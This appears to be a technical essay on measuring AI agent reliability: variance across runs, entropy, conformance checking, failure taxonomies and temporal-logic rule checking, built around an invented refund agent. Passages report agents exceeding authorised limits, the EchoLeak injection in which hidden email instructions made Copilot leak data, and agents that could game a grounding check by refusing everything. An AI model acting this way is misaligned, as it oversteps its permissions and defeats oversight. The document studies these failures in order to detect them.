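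A higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is more consistent between runs. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the ICC rose from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, both old models. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency. However, accuracy also rose from 6.6% to 44.2%, and an agent that nearly always fails has little room to vary. Their figures imply that the variance between runs of the same question roughly doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09, but the ICC still rose because the variance between questions grew even more.

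### Comparing two versions

Suppose the developer updates the refund agent's prompt, and skipped confirmations rise from 12 in 100 runs to 20 in 100. If the rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 12% of the time (a two-sided *p*-value of 0.12). The change isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

That doesn't show the update is safe. The 95% interval for the change runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of 18. Even if the true rates are 12% and 20%, a test with 100 runs per version has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, the number of runs per version has to be about

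(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 325

Comparing both versions on the same requests can reduce this number. For example, each version might run once on the same 100 requests. The old version skips the confirmation on 12 requests and the new one on 20, and both skip it on ten of the same requests. The update has therefore fixed two requests and broken ten. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, uses only these twelve requests and gives a *p*-value of 0.04. The totals are the same as before, but pairing removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others.

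Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement in benchmark score on their 500 tasks takes about nine complete passes per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These estimates are for a typical amount of variation among their agents and an 80% chance of detection. A two-point gain measured in a single pass is therefore weak evidence of progress.

### Measuring differences between paths

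Two runs can reach the same result through different steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of both results and steps for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors, and ran each task five times, at temperature zero for models that allow it.

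Their score for outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The refund agent scores 1 if success means a refund and an email, because every run ends that way, but 0.58 if success means following the confirmation rule.

For paths, they compare every pair of runs in two ways. One score compares how often each action occurs and ignores the order. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. Here are both scores for four refund variants compared with the most common path, L P C R E:

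| Variant | Difference | Action frequencies | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L C P R E | Harmless change of order | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| L P R E | No confirmation | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| L L P C R E | Harmless second lookup | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| L P C R R E | Second refund | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The harmless change of order affects the sequence score more than the missing confirmation does. A second lookup affects either score as much as a second payment would.

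Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied much more. They consider this a weakness in planning, though some of the variation may be harmless, such as checking the policy after the confirmation rather than before. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases.

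The overall score leaves out safety violations, because an agent that is safe in 99% of runs and catastrophic in the other 1% could still have a good average. Five runs of a task are also too few to find such a fault reliably, since behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in them.

### Weighing how likely a path is

Conventional alignment, a common form of conformance checking, finds the path in a process model that needs the fewest changes to match a recorded run. It ignores how common that path is. Suppose a new refund run follows L R E, with neither a policy check nor a confirmation, and the engineer compares it with a model that contains the five variants in the refund log. These are two of the possible matches:

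| Path in the model | Probability | Changes needed | Steps missing from the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L P R E | 0.12 | 1 | Policy check |
| L P C R E | 0.60 | 2 | Policy check and confirmation |

The conventional method picks L P R E, which is itself faulty, so it doesn't report the missing confirmation. Li and colleagues' stochastic alignment uses both the number of changes and the probability of the path, and the analyst decides how much weight to give each. With enough weight on probability, it picks L P C R E and reports both missing steps. In their example, a path with 10% probability that needs three changes may be a better match than one with 0.1% probability that needs two.

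The probabilities come from a stochastic process model. Each step has a weight, and the probability of taking it is its weight divided by the total weight of the steps available at that point. If the available steps are two with weights of 1 and 99, the model takes the second 99% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps in a path gives the probability of the path.

This method can fail when the rare path is the correct one. Suppose a bad prompt makes the agent skip the confirmation in 95 of 100 runs, and the other five follow L P C R E. An engineer builds a stochastic model from this log and uses it to check one of the five correct runs. The conventional method finds an exact match. If a stochastic alignment gives enough weight to probability, it matches the run to L P R E instead and reports the confirmation as an extra step.

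Wu and colleagues face the same difficulty when they combine several runs into one graph and treat rarely used branches as possible anomalies. In this example, asking for confirmation would be the rare branch, so their method would treat it as a possible anomaly.

Taking the probabilities from an approved process instead of the agent's own log avoids learning the agent's bad habit, but legitimate exceptions can still be rare. If only 1% of requests fall outside the refund policy, the correct refusal path, L P E, is also rare. A sensible precaution is to check first whether the approved model allows the exact run, and to use a stochastic alignment only if it doesn't.

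### Entropy

Entropy summarises the variety of paths in a single number. If variant *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the runs, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero if every run follows the same path, and log₂ *k* if the runs are spread evenly over *k* paths. The refund log has an entropy of 1.63 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.32 for its five paths.

In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) applies this formula to actions, tools, outcomes and whole paths, without treating high or low entropy as good in itself. For example, the refund agent with the bad prompt has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, far less than the original agent, although it skips the confirmation much more often. An agent that always skips the confirmation has an entropy of zero. An agent that follows every rule has an entropy of 1 bit if it checks the policy before the confirmation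 in half its runs and after it in the other half.

Arigbabu suggests inspecting the traces when entropy changes suddenly. He also recommends comparing path entropy with outcome entropy, since a robust agent may vary its path while its results stay stable. For the refund agent, outcome entropy depends on how success is defined, as does the consistency score.

There is little evidence that entropy helps in practice. Arigbabu's larger test used 72 synthetic runs with known patterns, so it mainly shows that the measures respond as intended. His test with real models had only six runs, three in each of two agent frameworks. Path entropy was zero in both frameworks because the software recorded every run as the same five planning steps. An engineer could mistake this for consistent behaviour, but the activity mapping was too coarse to show any differences.

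The number of runs also limits the measured entropy. Ten runs can give at most 3.32 bits, however varied the agent is, and 100 can give at most 6.64. For an agent like SWE-agent, which rarely repeats a path, the measured entropy would keep rising as the log grew. An engineer comparing last month's 1,000 runs with this week's 100 should therefore first draw a random 100 from the larger log.

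## Deciding which deviations are faults

Frequency can't separate the faults in the refund log from the harmless variation. The departures from L P C R E are a harmless change of order (20 runs), a missing confirmation (12), a harmless second lookup (6) and a double refund (2). Any threshold low enough to accept the second lookup also accepts the missing confirmation.

A rare path may be the best response to a problem. Suppose the payment service rejects a refund with an error confirming that no money has moved, and the agent tries again. The labels are L P C R R E, the same as in the two runs that paid twice, but this customer receives only one payment. Or suppose the service is down and the agent passes the request to staff. That path might occur once in 1,000 runs, and the shop would want the agent to keep taking it when the service is down.

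A common deviation can also be a fault every time it occurs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their limits on data, tools, scope and time over four runs of each task. On tasks where an agent exceeded a limit at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. The exception was one model that rarely completed its tasks, at about 44%. Filtering out rare behaviour wouldn't remove deviations like these.

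The standard for judging a deviation therefore has to come from outside the log. Human factors researchers have long faced the same problem with pilots, nurses and plant operators, who also depart from written procedures.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel, in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, distinguishes how people think work is done from how it is actually done. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams call these "work as imagined" and "work as done", and argue that the distinction lets us study the gap between them without insisting that one side is right. The people who do the work know it in detail, and their first priority is to meet the goals they are responsible for.

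On this view, a deviation from a process model may reflect a fault in the model or in the run. Whoever drew the refund flowchart may have assumed one lookup per order. If the first lookup sometimes returns an incomplete record, a second lookup is sensible and the flowchart needs to allow it.

The idea carries over to agents fairly well, except that an agent's explanations are weaker evidence than an employee's. A shop can ask an employee why she looked up an order twice, but an engineer can treat an agent's written reasons only as a lead and has to rely more on what the first lookup returned. The shop also eventually has to decide whether L P R E is acceptable, because that path moves money without the customer's confirmation.

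### Slips, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, sorted human failures by their origin. Slips and lapses are failures of execution, mistakes are failures of planning or problem solving, and violations are motivational problems. Suppose a human employee had produced the path L P R E. There are at least three possible explanations:

- She meant to ask for confirmation, but a phone call interrupted her and she forgot (a lapse).
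- She thought "please refund me" already counted as confirmation (a mistake).
- She knew the rule and skipped it to get through the queue (a violation).

The event log is identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A screen that locks the refund button would help with the lapse, a clearer policy with the mistake, and perhaps a lighter workload with the violation. Reason argues on similar grounds that different types of error need different methods of risk management.

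Mistakes are also harder to detect than slips. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's explanation that in a mistake the actions follow the plan, but the plan is inadequate. If the shop's policy check uses the wrong time limit for returns, a run can refund an order it shouldn't while still following L P C R E, so comparing the run with the flowchart finds no deviation.

In runtime verification, "violation" means any broken rule, whatever the reason. An alert with that label doesn't imply that the agent knew the rule and chose to break it.

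### Categories that can be tested on an agent

It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend to ask for confirmation and then forget. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) try to avoid this problem by defining "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or action, without assuming a human-like mental state. Drawing on accident analysis in fields such as aviation, they list these errors as one of three types of cause, alongside system factors (such as training data or the system prompt) and contextual factors (such as a broken tool or a malicious web page).

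Choosing between these errors can still be hard in practice. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had identified them and complied anyway. The contextual factor was much clearer, because the email either contained malicious instructions or it didn't.

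Testing whether a model can do a failed step in isolation can sometimes replace guesses about what it was attending to. *Aegis* (2025) studied failures in which an agent had the information it needed but didn't use it correctly. With GPT-4.1, these made up 75% of failures on airline tasks and 88% on retail tasks. The model could apply the same rules correctly when it received them in isolation, but extra information made it less reliable. These failures resemble slips because the model was capable of the step.

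An engineer could test the twelve refund runs in the same way, by giving the model only the policy and the customer's messages and asking several times whether the customer has confirmed. If it consistently answers "no", something in the longer context probably caused the error. If it answers "yes", the instructions may need a clearer definition of confirmation.

| Category | What it means for a person | What an engineer can check in an agent |
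|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | The action didn't follow a sound intention | Whether the model gets the step right in isolation |
| Mistake | The plan was faulty | Whether the model also gets the step wrong in isolation |
| Violation | The person chose to break a known rule | Whether the rule was in the model's input, but not whether there was a choice |
| External condition | Something outside the person's control went wrong | Timeouts, ambiguous requests or planted instructions |
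| Recovery | Somebody noticed the error and corrected it | Whether a payment was stopped or reversed |

Recovery is a particularly easy idea to apply to agent logs because recoveries are recorded as events. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies what happens after an error by whether anyone noticed it in time, could still stop the action, regained control and could undo the harm. Both double refunds in the log fail the last test because neither run contains a reversal. A run that paid twice and immediately reversed one payment would still have broken the one-refund rule, but the fault would be much less serious.

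There is little evidence that these methods help with agents. *OntoPret* (2025) uses Reason's categories to help machines interpret human deviations, which is the opposite problem. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes investigating AI incidents with CAST, a method that traces an accident through the controls that should have prevented it. Investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima disaster, but those cases don't show how well it would work on agents. Nobody appears to have shown that classifying agents' faults in these ways leads to better repairs.

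### Gradual drift

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion of the O-ring seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her work and that of Sidney Dekker, who described how each small adaptation under competitive pressure makes the next easier to justify.

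An engineer who rebuilds the process model each month and compares it only with the previous month's model could miss gradual drift. Suppose the refund agent runs 100 times a month and skips the confirmation in 12 runs in January, then in three more each month, reaching 24 in May. No month differs significantly from the one before (every *p*-value is above 0.5), but January and May do differ significantly (*p* = 0.03). The comparison therefore has to include a fixed baseline, such as January's log, though even that is a poor standard if 12% was already too high.

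Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to companies that develop AI, not to agent traces. It also applies to the people who review an agent's alerts. If they close every alert about a missing confirmation because no customer has complained, they may come to see the rule as unnecessary.

*Agent Drift* (2026) argues that an agent's behaviour can also shift during a long session because context and shared memory accumulate, even if the model's parameters don't change. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) found an example in language models that direct a humanoid robot. Once the conversation showed that the battery was critically low, some models refused tasks without repeating the full sensor check. The refusals were correct, so the paper counts this as a procedural error and not a safety violation. Skipping the check would lead to a wrong refusal if someone had recharged the battery.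 The 100 refund runs can't reveal this kind of drift, because each is a separate short session.

### Observing ordinary work

Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, notes that aircraft accidents are infrequent, highly visible and exhaustively investigated. But accident reports don't show how often crews make the same errors and land safely. To find this out, trained observers in line operations safety audits sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the crew's errors. They also record "threats", which are outside conditions the crew has to manage, such as bad weather.

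*On error management* reports that observers found an average of two threats and two errors per flight, and that more than half of the errors were violations. The article suggests technical training for errors of proficiency and team training for errors of communication or decision. Procedural errors can result from human limitations or indicate that the procedure needs to change, and violations may also stem from poor procedures.

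A deviation found in a failed run isn't necessarily the cause of the failure. Suppose an engineer finds a second lookup in eight of ten refund runs that led to complaints, and in 40 of 50 runs that didn't. The rate is 80% in both groups, so second lookups don't distinguish them.

Agents are easier to audit than pilots because their traces already exist and no observer has to sit in the cockpit. Yet studies of agents often start from known failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) built a taxonomy from completed investigations of one live system, and it acknowledges that this design excluded failures nobody had noticed. Such failures may be common. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures produced a plausible but unusable answer and no explicit error. The customers in the twelve refund runs without a confirmation might never complain, because they received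 the money they had asked for.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory quotes a review of hospital monitoring that found very little overlap between the problems that different methods detect. Complaints, automatic alerts and random samples are therefore all useful.

### Finding the rules

A shop can look for rules in three places before it labels any runs. It can interview the staff who handle refunds, mine the records of their past work, and read the written policy. The results might look like this (all invented):

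| Question | Staff | Records of human work | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a confirmation necessary? | Not below €10 | Missing from 30% of refunds, mostly small ones | Always |
| May an order have two refund attempts? | Yes, if the first payment failed | Two attempts on 1% of orders, but one payment each | Not mentioned |
| Must the policy check come before the confirmation? | No | It does in 75% of cases | Not mentioned |

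The disagreements are the most useful part. Staff and records both indicate an exception for small refunds, but that shows only that the exception exists in practice. Someone responsible for the policy has to approve or reject it. The second row shows a normal recovery that the policy's author didn't consider. In the third row, the records suggest a rule that nobody needs.

In *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) rely much more heavily on the records. They took 21,488 events from eight years of Commitizen, an open-source software project, and sorted the project's 589 contributors into eight roles. For each role they mined a process graph, removing activities and arrows that made up less than about 2% of the events. They also mined DECLARE constraints with a minimum support of 0.5, then gave the results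 to a coding assistant that built a team of agents. They describe the constraints as "normative" and use them as guardrails.

Mining rules from common behaviour can turn bad habits into rules. If support is the share of cases in which a constraint holds, a threshold of 0.5 makes a rule of whatever a bare majority of cases do. In the refund log, the resulting rules would include two that the shop wants, that a confirmation comes before a refund (88 runs) and that no run has two refunds (98 runs). But they would also require the policy check to come before the confirmation (68 runs) and each run to have exactly one lookup (94 runs). Enforcing those two constraints would block 26 harmless runs. In a shop where staff skipped most confirmations, the same method would miss the confirmation rule and could produce a rule against asking for confirmation.

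In the Commitizen records, six of the eight roles had only one type of activity, so informative constraints were available only for bots and for people who report issues. One constraint in the paper requires the activity "closed" to occur at least once. That may describe most past issues, but it would be a harmful rule for an agent if it led the agent to close issues that still needed work.

Bala and colleagues ran three basic tests on the finished application, and it sent each issue to a suitable agent. They present these as sanity checks, not evidence of general effectiveness. Ten students and university staff also rated the written descriptions of four agents. They found the tasks clear (a median of 4 out of 5) but struggled to tell when an agent could act alone and when it had to wait for approval (a median of 2). Commits and issue updates seldom record who was allowed to do what, so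 more mining of the same records might not fill this gap.

### Labelling deviations

Once the shop has draft rules, several people should independently label a sample of deviations as faults or harmless. Their disagreements show where a rule is unclear. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

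Suppose two employees label the 40 refund runs that depart from L P C R E. The first marks 14 as faults. The second marks ten of those 14, because she accepts "please refund me" as a confirmation in the other four. They agree on 36 of the 40 runs, or 90%. Chance agreement is 57.5%, so kappa is 0.76. That is fairly high, but the four disagreements matter more than the score because they show that the shop has never defined a confirmation.

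Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is rare or very common. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected proposed labels for agents' failures and agreed on 97.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.53. The reviewers accepted nearly every label, so they would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance.

### How MAST was built

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used set of labels for failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by having six experts read 150 traces from five agent frameworks. It groups 14 failure modes into three categories: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Three annotators then labelled five traces in each of three rounds, and their agreement reached a kappa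 of 0.88.

This agreement is strong, but it was measured on only 15 traces, among people who had worked on the definitions together. A new reader might apply the labels less consistently. A language model labelled most of the 1,642 traces in the published dataset, and people labelled only a small part. Only 21 traces have labels from three people each. The model's agreement with human labels was 0.77, and 0.79 on systems and tasks outside the original set.

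Later work supports MAST's broad categories more than its individual modes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, found that MAST's three categories closely matched its own groups of failures, but it formed those groups from lists that included MAST's modes, so some resemblance was inevitable. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three observed failures with MAST and found that one didn't fit any single mode cleanly. A labelling procedure can hide such cases by forcing a choice. For example, a separate project also called *Aegis* (2025) told a language model to assign exactly one of the 14 modes to each error and to choose the closest if none clearly matched.

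Asking people to describe failures before they see a taxonomy can show whether it is missing categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that its taxonomy covered most of the failures people described this way. When annotators could see the taxonomy, their sets of labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones.

Agreement varies greatly with the question, even among people who know the subject:

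| Source | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | MAST's failure modes | 0.88 |
| *Repair or Resample?* (2026) | Type of step where the run failed | 0.81 |
| *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) | An interpretation of a reasoning failure | 0.66 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) | Whether agents had grounded their shared information | 0.40 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Whether progress had repeated or stalled | 0.37 |

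The values come from different data and versions of kappa, so small differences mean little. A program can assign some categories, which avoids disagreement between annotators. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) used scripts to detect errors such as moving an object from a bin that didn't contain it. The scripts always give the same label to the same log, but the researchers still had to inspect a sample to check that the labels were right.

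Language models can label far more traces than people can, but their agreement with one another is poor evidence that they are right. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which is about astronomy, not agents, agreement between models was about 0.6, three times what comparison with people supported. The human raters didn't agree well with one another either, which suggested that the categories were at fault. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* adds that low agreement between one person and a model may come from a poor model or prompt or from an unclear category, and that only a second person's labels can show which. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) accordingly reports agreement between people separately from agreement between a person and a model.

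A repeated refund call could be a sensible retry or a fault. The three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* faced the same kind of decision when they labelled 536 failures. All three chose the same failed step in 74% of cases, but in the weakest category they often disagreed about whether an agent was repeating itself or still making progress. The researchers then wrote an explicit rule for telling the two apart. The shop could do the same by treating a second refund call as a fault unless the payment record shows that the first payment failed.

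## Checking finished runs against written rules

Once the shop has settled its rules, a program can check every finished run against them. It can measure how far a run deviates from a process model, as in conformance checking, or test each rule separately, as in runtime verification. The two approaches rank the refund agent's runs very differently.

### Aligning a run with a fixed path

An alignment matches a recorded run with the closest path that a process model allows. At each step, the run either matches the model, contains an extra activity, or lacks an activity that the model requires. Extra and missing activities carry penalties, and the software searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes alignments as the state of the art in conformance checking.

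Suppose the model allows only L P C R E, and every extra or missing activity costs 1. The run without a confirmation then has this alignment, with a dash for the gap:

```
run:    L  P  –  R  E
model:  L  P  C  R  E
```

Its cost is 1. To compare runs of different lengths, process miners convert the cost into a fitness between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment / worst-case cost)

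In the worst case nothing matches, so every activity in the run is extra and every activity in the model's path is missing. For L P R E, that would be 4 + 5 = 9 mismatches. The run has one, so its fitness is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89.

| Variant | Runs | Cost | Worst-case cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L P C R E | 60 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| L C P R E (harmless reordering) | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| L P R E (no confirmation) | 12 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
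| L L P C R E (harmless second lookup) | 6 | 1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| L P C R R E (double refund) | 2 | 1 | 11 | 0.91 |

The fitness of the whole log is the average over the variants, weighted by their number of runs, which comes to 0.94.

Like the sequence scores that measure consistency between runs, these scores are a poor guide to how serious a deviation is. The harmless reordering has the lowest fitness because the alignment counts one moved step as both a missing activity and an extra one. The 26 harmless runs account for three quarters of the log's lost fitness. An agent that skipped the confirmation every time would have a log fitness of 0.89, while one that always asked for confirmation before checking the policy would have 0.80.

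Long runs make the problem worse. If the approved path had 100 steps and the agent left out only the confirmation, the fitness would be 1 − 1/199, or 0.995.

The list of extra and missing steps is more useful than the score because it shows an engineer where to look. But the list isn't always unique. In one alignment of L C P R E, the policy check is out of place, and in another, the confirmation is. Both alignments have two deviations.

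### Better models and weighted costs

An engineer can fix some of this by changing the model. If the model lets P and C happen in either order and allows repeated lookups, all 86 harmless runs have a fitness of 1 and the 14 faulty runs fall below it. The double refund still has a slightly higher fitness than the missing confirmation, but only because the run is longer.

Changing the costs also helps. Schwanen, Pakusa and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, point out that one change to a run may be unproblematic while another has a dramatic effect on whether the process is correct. Suppose an extra refund or a missing confirmation costs 10, and every other change still costs 1. Even with the original fixed path, the scores now separate the faults from the harmless runs:

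| Variant | Fitness with equal costs | Fitness with weighted costs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless second lookup | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Harmless reordering | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Double refund | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| No confirmation | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The log fitness falls only from 0.94 to 0.93, so an engineer who looked only at the average would miss the improvement. Someone who knows what a double payment costs the shop has to set the weights, because the log doesn't contain that information.

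Alignments can be slow to compute for complicated models. Schwanen and colleagues prove that finding the best alignment is NP-complete even for process trees, the nested models that an inductive miner produces. So no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but an efficient one exists for trees in which each activity appears only once. For a model of five refund steps, alignments are quick to compute even if activities repeat.

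Unlike a list of rules, an alignment can find faults nobody anticipated. Suppose the agent follows L P C R E but also changes the customer's delivery address. The alignment shows the change as an extra activity, even though the shop has no rule about addresses and the run keeps all three refund rules.

### Rules in temporal logic

A model of the whole path often specifies more than necessary. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes this argument with a three-agent weather assistant. It draws a complete state machine for the assistant, then replaces it with three partial rules. One rule requires that after the main agent hands over to the greeting agent, the next tool call is the greeting and the one after that hands control back.

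The assistant broke no rules in ten conversations when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a small Llama 3.2 model ran the greeting and farewell agents, the assistant broke rules in some of another ten conversations. The test is tiny and the models are old, but it is a good example of using short rules to check whether changing a model has broken something. Because the rules use the word "next", a harmless extra call between the handover and the greeting would also count as a violation.

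The refund rules need looser terms, such as "at some earlier point". Temporal logic provides these as operators, which are true or false at each event in a run:

| Operator | Name | When it is true at an event |
|---|---|---|
| □*x* | always | *x* is true now and at every later event |
| ◇*x* | eventually | *x* is true now or at some later event |
| ◆*x* | once in the past | *x* is true now or at some earlier event |
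| ○*x* | next | there is a next event and *x* is true at it |

With → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the shop's rules become:

- **Confirmation rule:** □(R → (◆P ∧ ◆C))
- **One-refund rule:** □(R → ¬○◇R)
- **Email rule:** □(R → ◇E)

In words, every refund has a policy check and a confirmation somewhere before it, no refund has another refund after it, and every refund has an email after it. The one-refund rule needs the "next" operator because "eventually" includes the present. Without "next", even a single refund would break the rule because it would count as its own second refund.

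A run keeps a rule if the formula is true at the run's first event. Here are the verdicts for all five variants:

| Variant | Runs | Confirmation rule | One-refund rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L P C R E | 60 | kept | kept | kept |
| L C P R E | 20 | kept | kept | kept |
| L P R E | 12 | broken | kept | kept |
| L L P C R E | 6 | kept | kept | kept |
| L P C R R E | 2 | kept | broken | kept |

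The rules pick out exactly the fourteen faulty runs because the shop had already decided what counts as a fault and the log has the right labels.

An agent can also follow the rules without doing its job. A run that only looks up the order satisfies all three rules, because each rule applies only if there is a refund. A developer therefore needs a separate test of whether customers who are owed a refund receive one.

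### Adding orders, amounts and deadlines

The formulas above contain only activity labels, so they would miss a refund of order 1043 that followed a policy check and confirmation for order 1042. The rule has to name the order:

□ ∀*o*. (refund(*o*) → (◆policy(*o*) ∧ ◆confirm(*o*)))

The symbol ∀*o* means "for every order *o*". This version requires an earlier policy check and confirmation for order 1043. The run contains neither, so the checker reports a violation. The rule could also include the amount, so that agreeing to a €30 refund wouldn't count as agreeing to a €20 one. Naming the order also corrects the one-refund rule, which would otherwise forbid refunding two different orders in one run.

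A program can check such a formula by collecting every order number in the run, substituting each into the formula and testing the results one by one. Elkoussy and Perez use this method in AgentLTL.

Deadlines need one more addition, a time window on the operator. If a confirmation is valid for only 24 hours, the rule becomes:

□ ∀*o*. (refund(*o*) → ◆[0, 24 h] confirm(*o*))

Kekatos and colleagues tested three rules with time windows on logs they wrote themselves, because the benchmark recordings have no clock times. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if somebody had consented within the previous 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passed and an identical export at hour 48 was a violation. After a new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passed. The other rules limited a device to two actions in any six-hour period and made an authorisation expire after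 eight hours.

They also wrote a log of 20 events in a smart building. The monitor flagged all six actions that broke a rule and none of the seven that complied. One of the six broke a rule only because it came late. A compressor started four hours after a damper opened, and the rule allowed three. These tests show that the logic can express deadlines, but they don't measure how often agents miss them.

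### A compliance score

A verdict on each rule is precise, but developers often want a single number to compare agents or to train one. AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and computes

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

Suppose the shop gives the confirmation and one-refund rules a weight of 3 each and the email rule a weight of 1. Each faulty run then scores 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, and every other run scores 1. The average over the log is 0.94, the same as the alignment fitness with equal costs, but here only the fourteen faulty runs lower the average.

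AgentLTL has no operator for the past, but its `Before` shortcut is true if the first use of one tool comes earlier than the first use of another, and false if either tool is never used. An agent that correctly refuses a refund never calls the refund tool, so it would break the rule "confirmation `Before` refund". The "weak until" operator avoids this because it can express "no refund until there is a confirmation", which a run with no refund also satisfies.

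For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez wrote twelve kinds of task that follow a set procedure, such as looping until a total reaches a target. The tools do simple arithmetic and have meaningless names like `tool_a`. A program carries out each procedure correctly, records the calls, and derives rules from that one correct trace in six layers:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
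| Branching | The agent took the right branch and avoided the wrong one | 2.0 |
| Arguments from the prompt | Values given in the task appear in the calls | 1.5 |
| Overall sequence | The required calls occur in the right order | 4.0 |
| Order within pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
| Call counts | The agent made each call the right number of times | 3.0 |
| Exact arguments | All values are right, including calculated ones | 1.0 |

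Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic error can make many later values wrong. Without the layers, such an error could give an agent a score near zero even if it followed the procedure perfectly.

All seven models tested did worst on checks of the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of these checks but gave the correct answer in 94% of runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had much higher compliance, at 0.87, but was correct in only 43% of runs. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the ordering failures to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires one at a time.

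Whether such a shortcut matters depends on the task. Two independent sums give the same results in either order, so a low score may reflect a harmless departure from the model trace. But sending a refund at the same time as the policy check is a fault, because the agent commits the money before it knows whether the policy allows the refund.

#### Checking that answers come from tools

AgentLTL can also check whether the facts in an agent's answer came from its tools. The rule requires every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in some tool result. If the refund agent's email mentions €30 and order 1042, both values must appear in the tool results.

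Elkoussy and Perez tested this rule with questions about where to find functions and classes in 16 public software projects. Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its answers passed the check. Correct answers were more common for popular projects, which suggests the models were relying on memory. The researchers caution that popular projects also differ in size and complexity, so popularity may not be the reason.

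When the models were prompted to use only evidence they had retrieved or else refuse to answer, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. A refusal contains no names or numbers to check, so it passes automatically. A developer who rewarded an agent only for passing this check could train it to refuse everything.

#### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Compliance made up half of the reward. The correctness of the answer and the run's similarity to the correct trace each made up a quarter.

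| Test | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of procedure not seen in training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Tool names not seen in training | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had often cycled through its tools without making progress.

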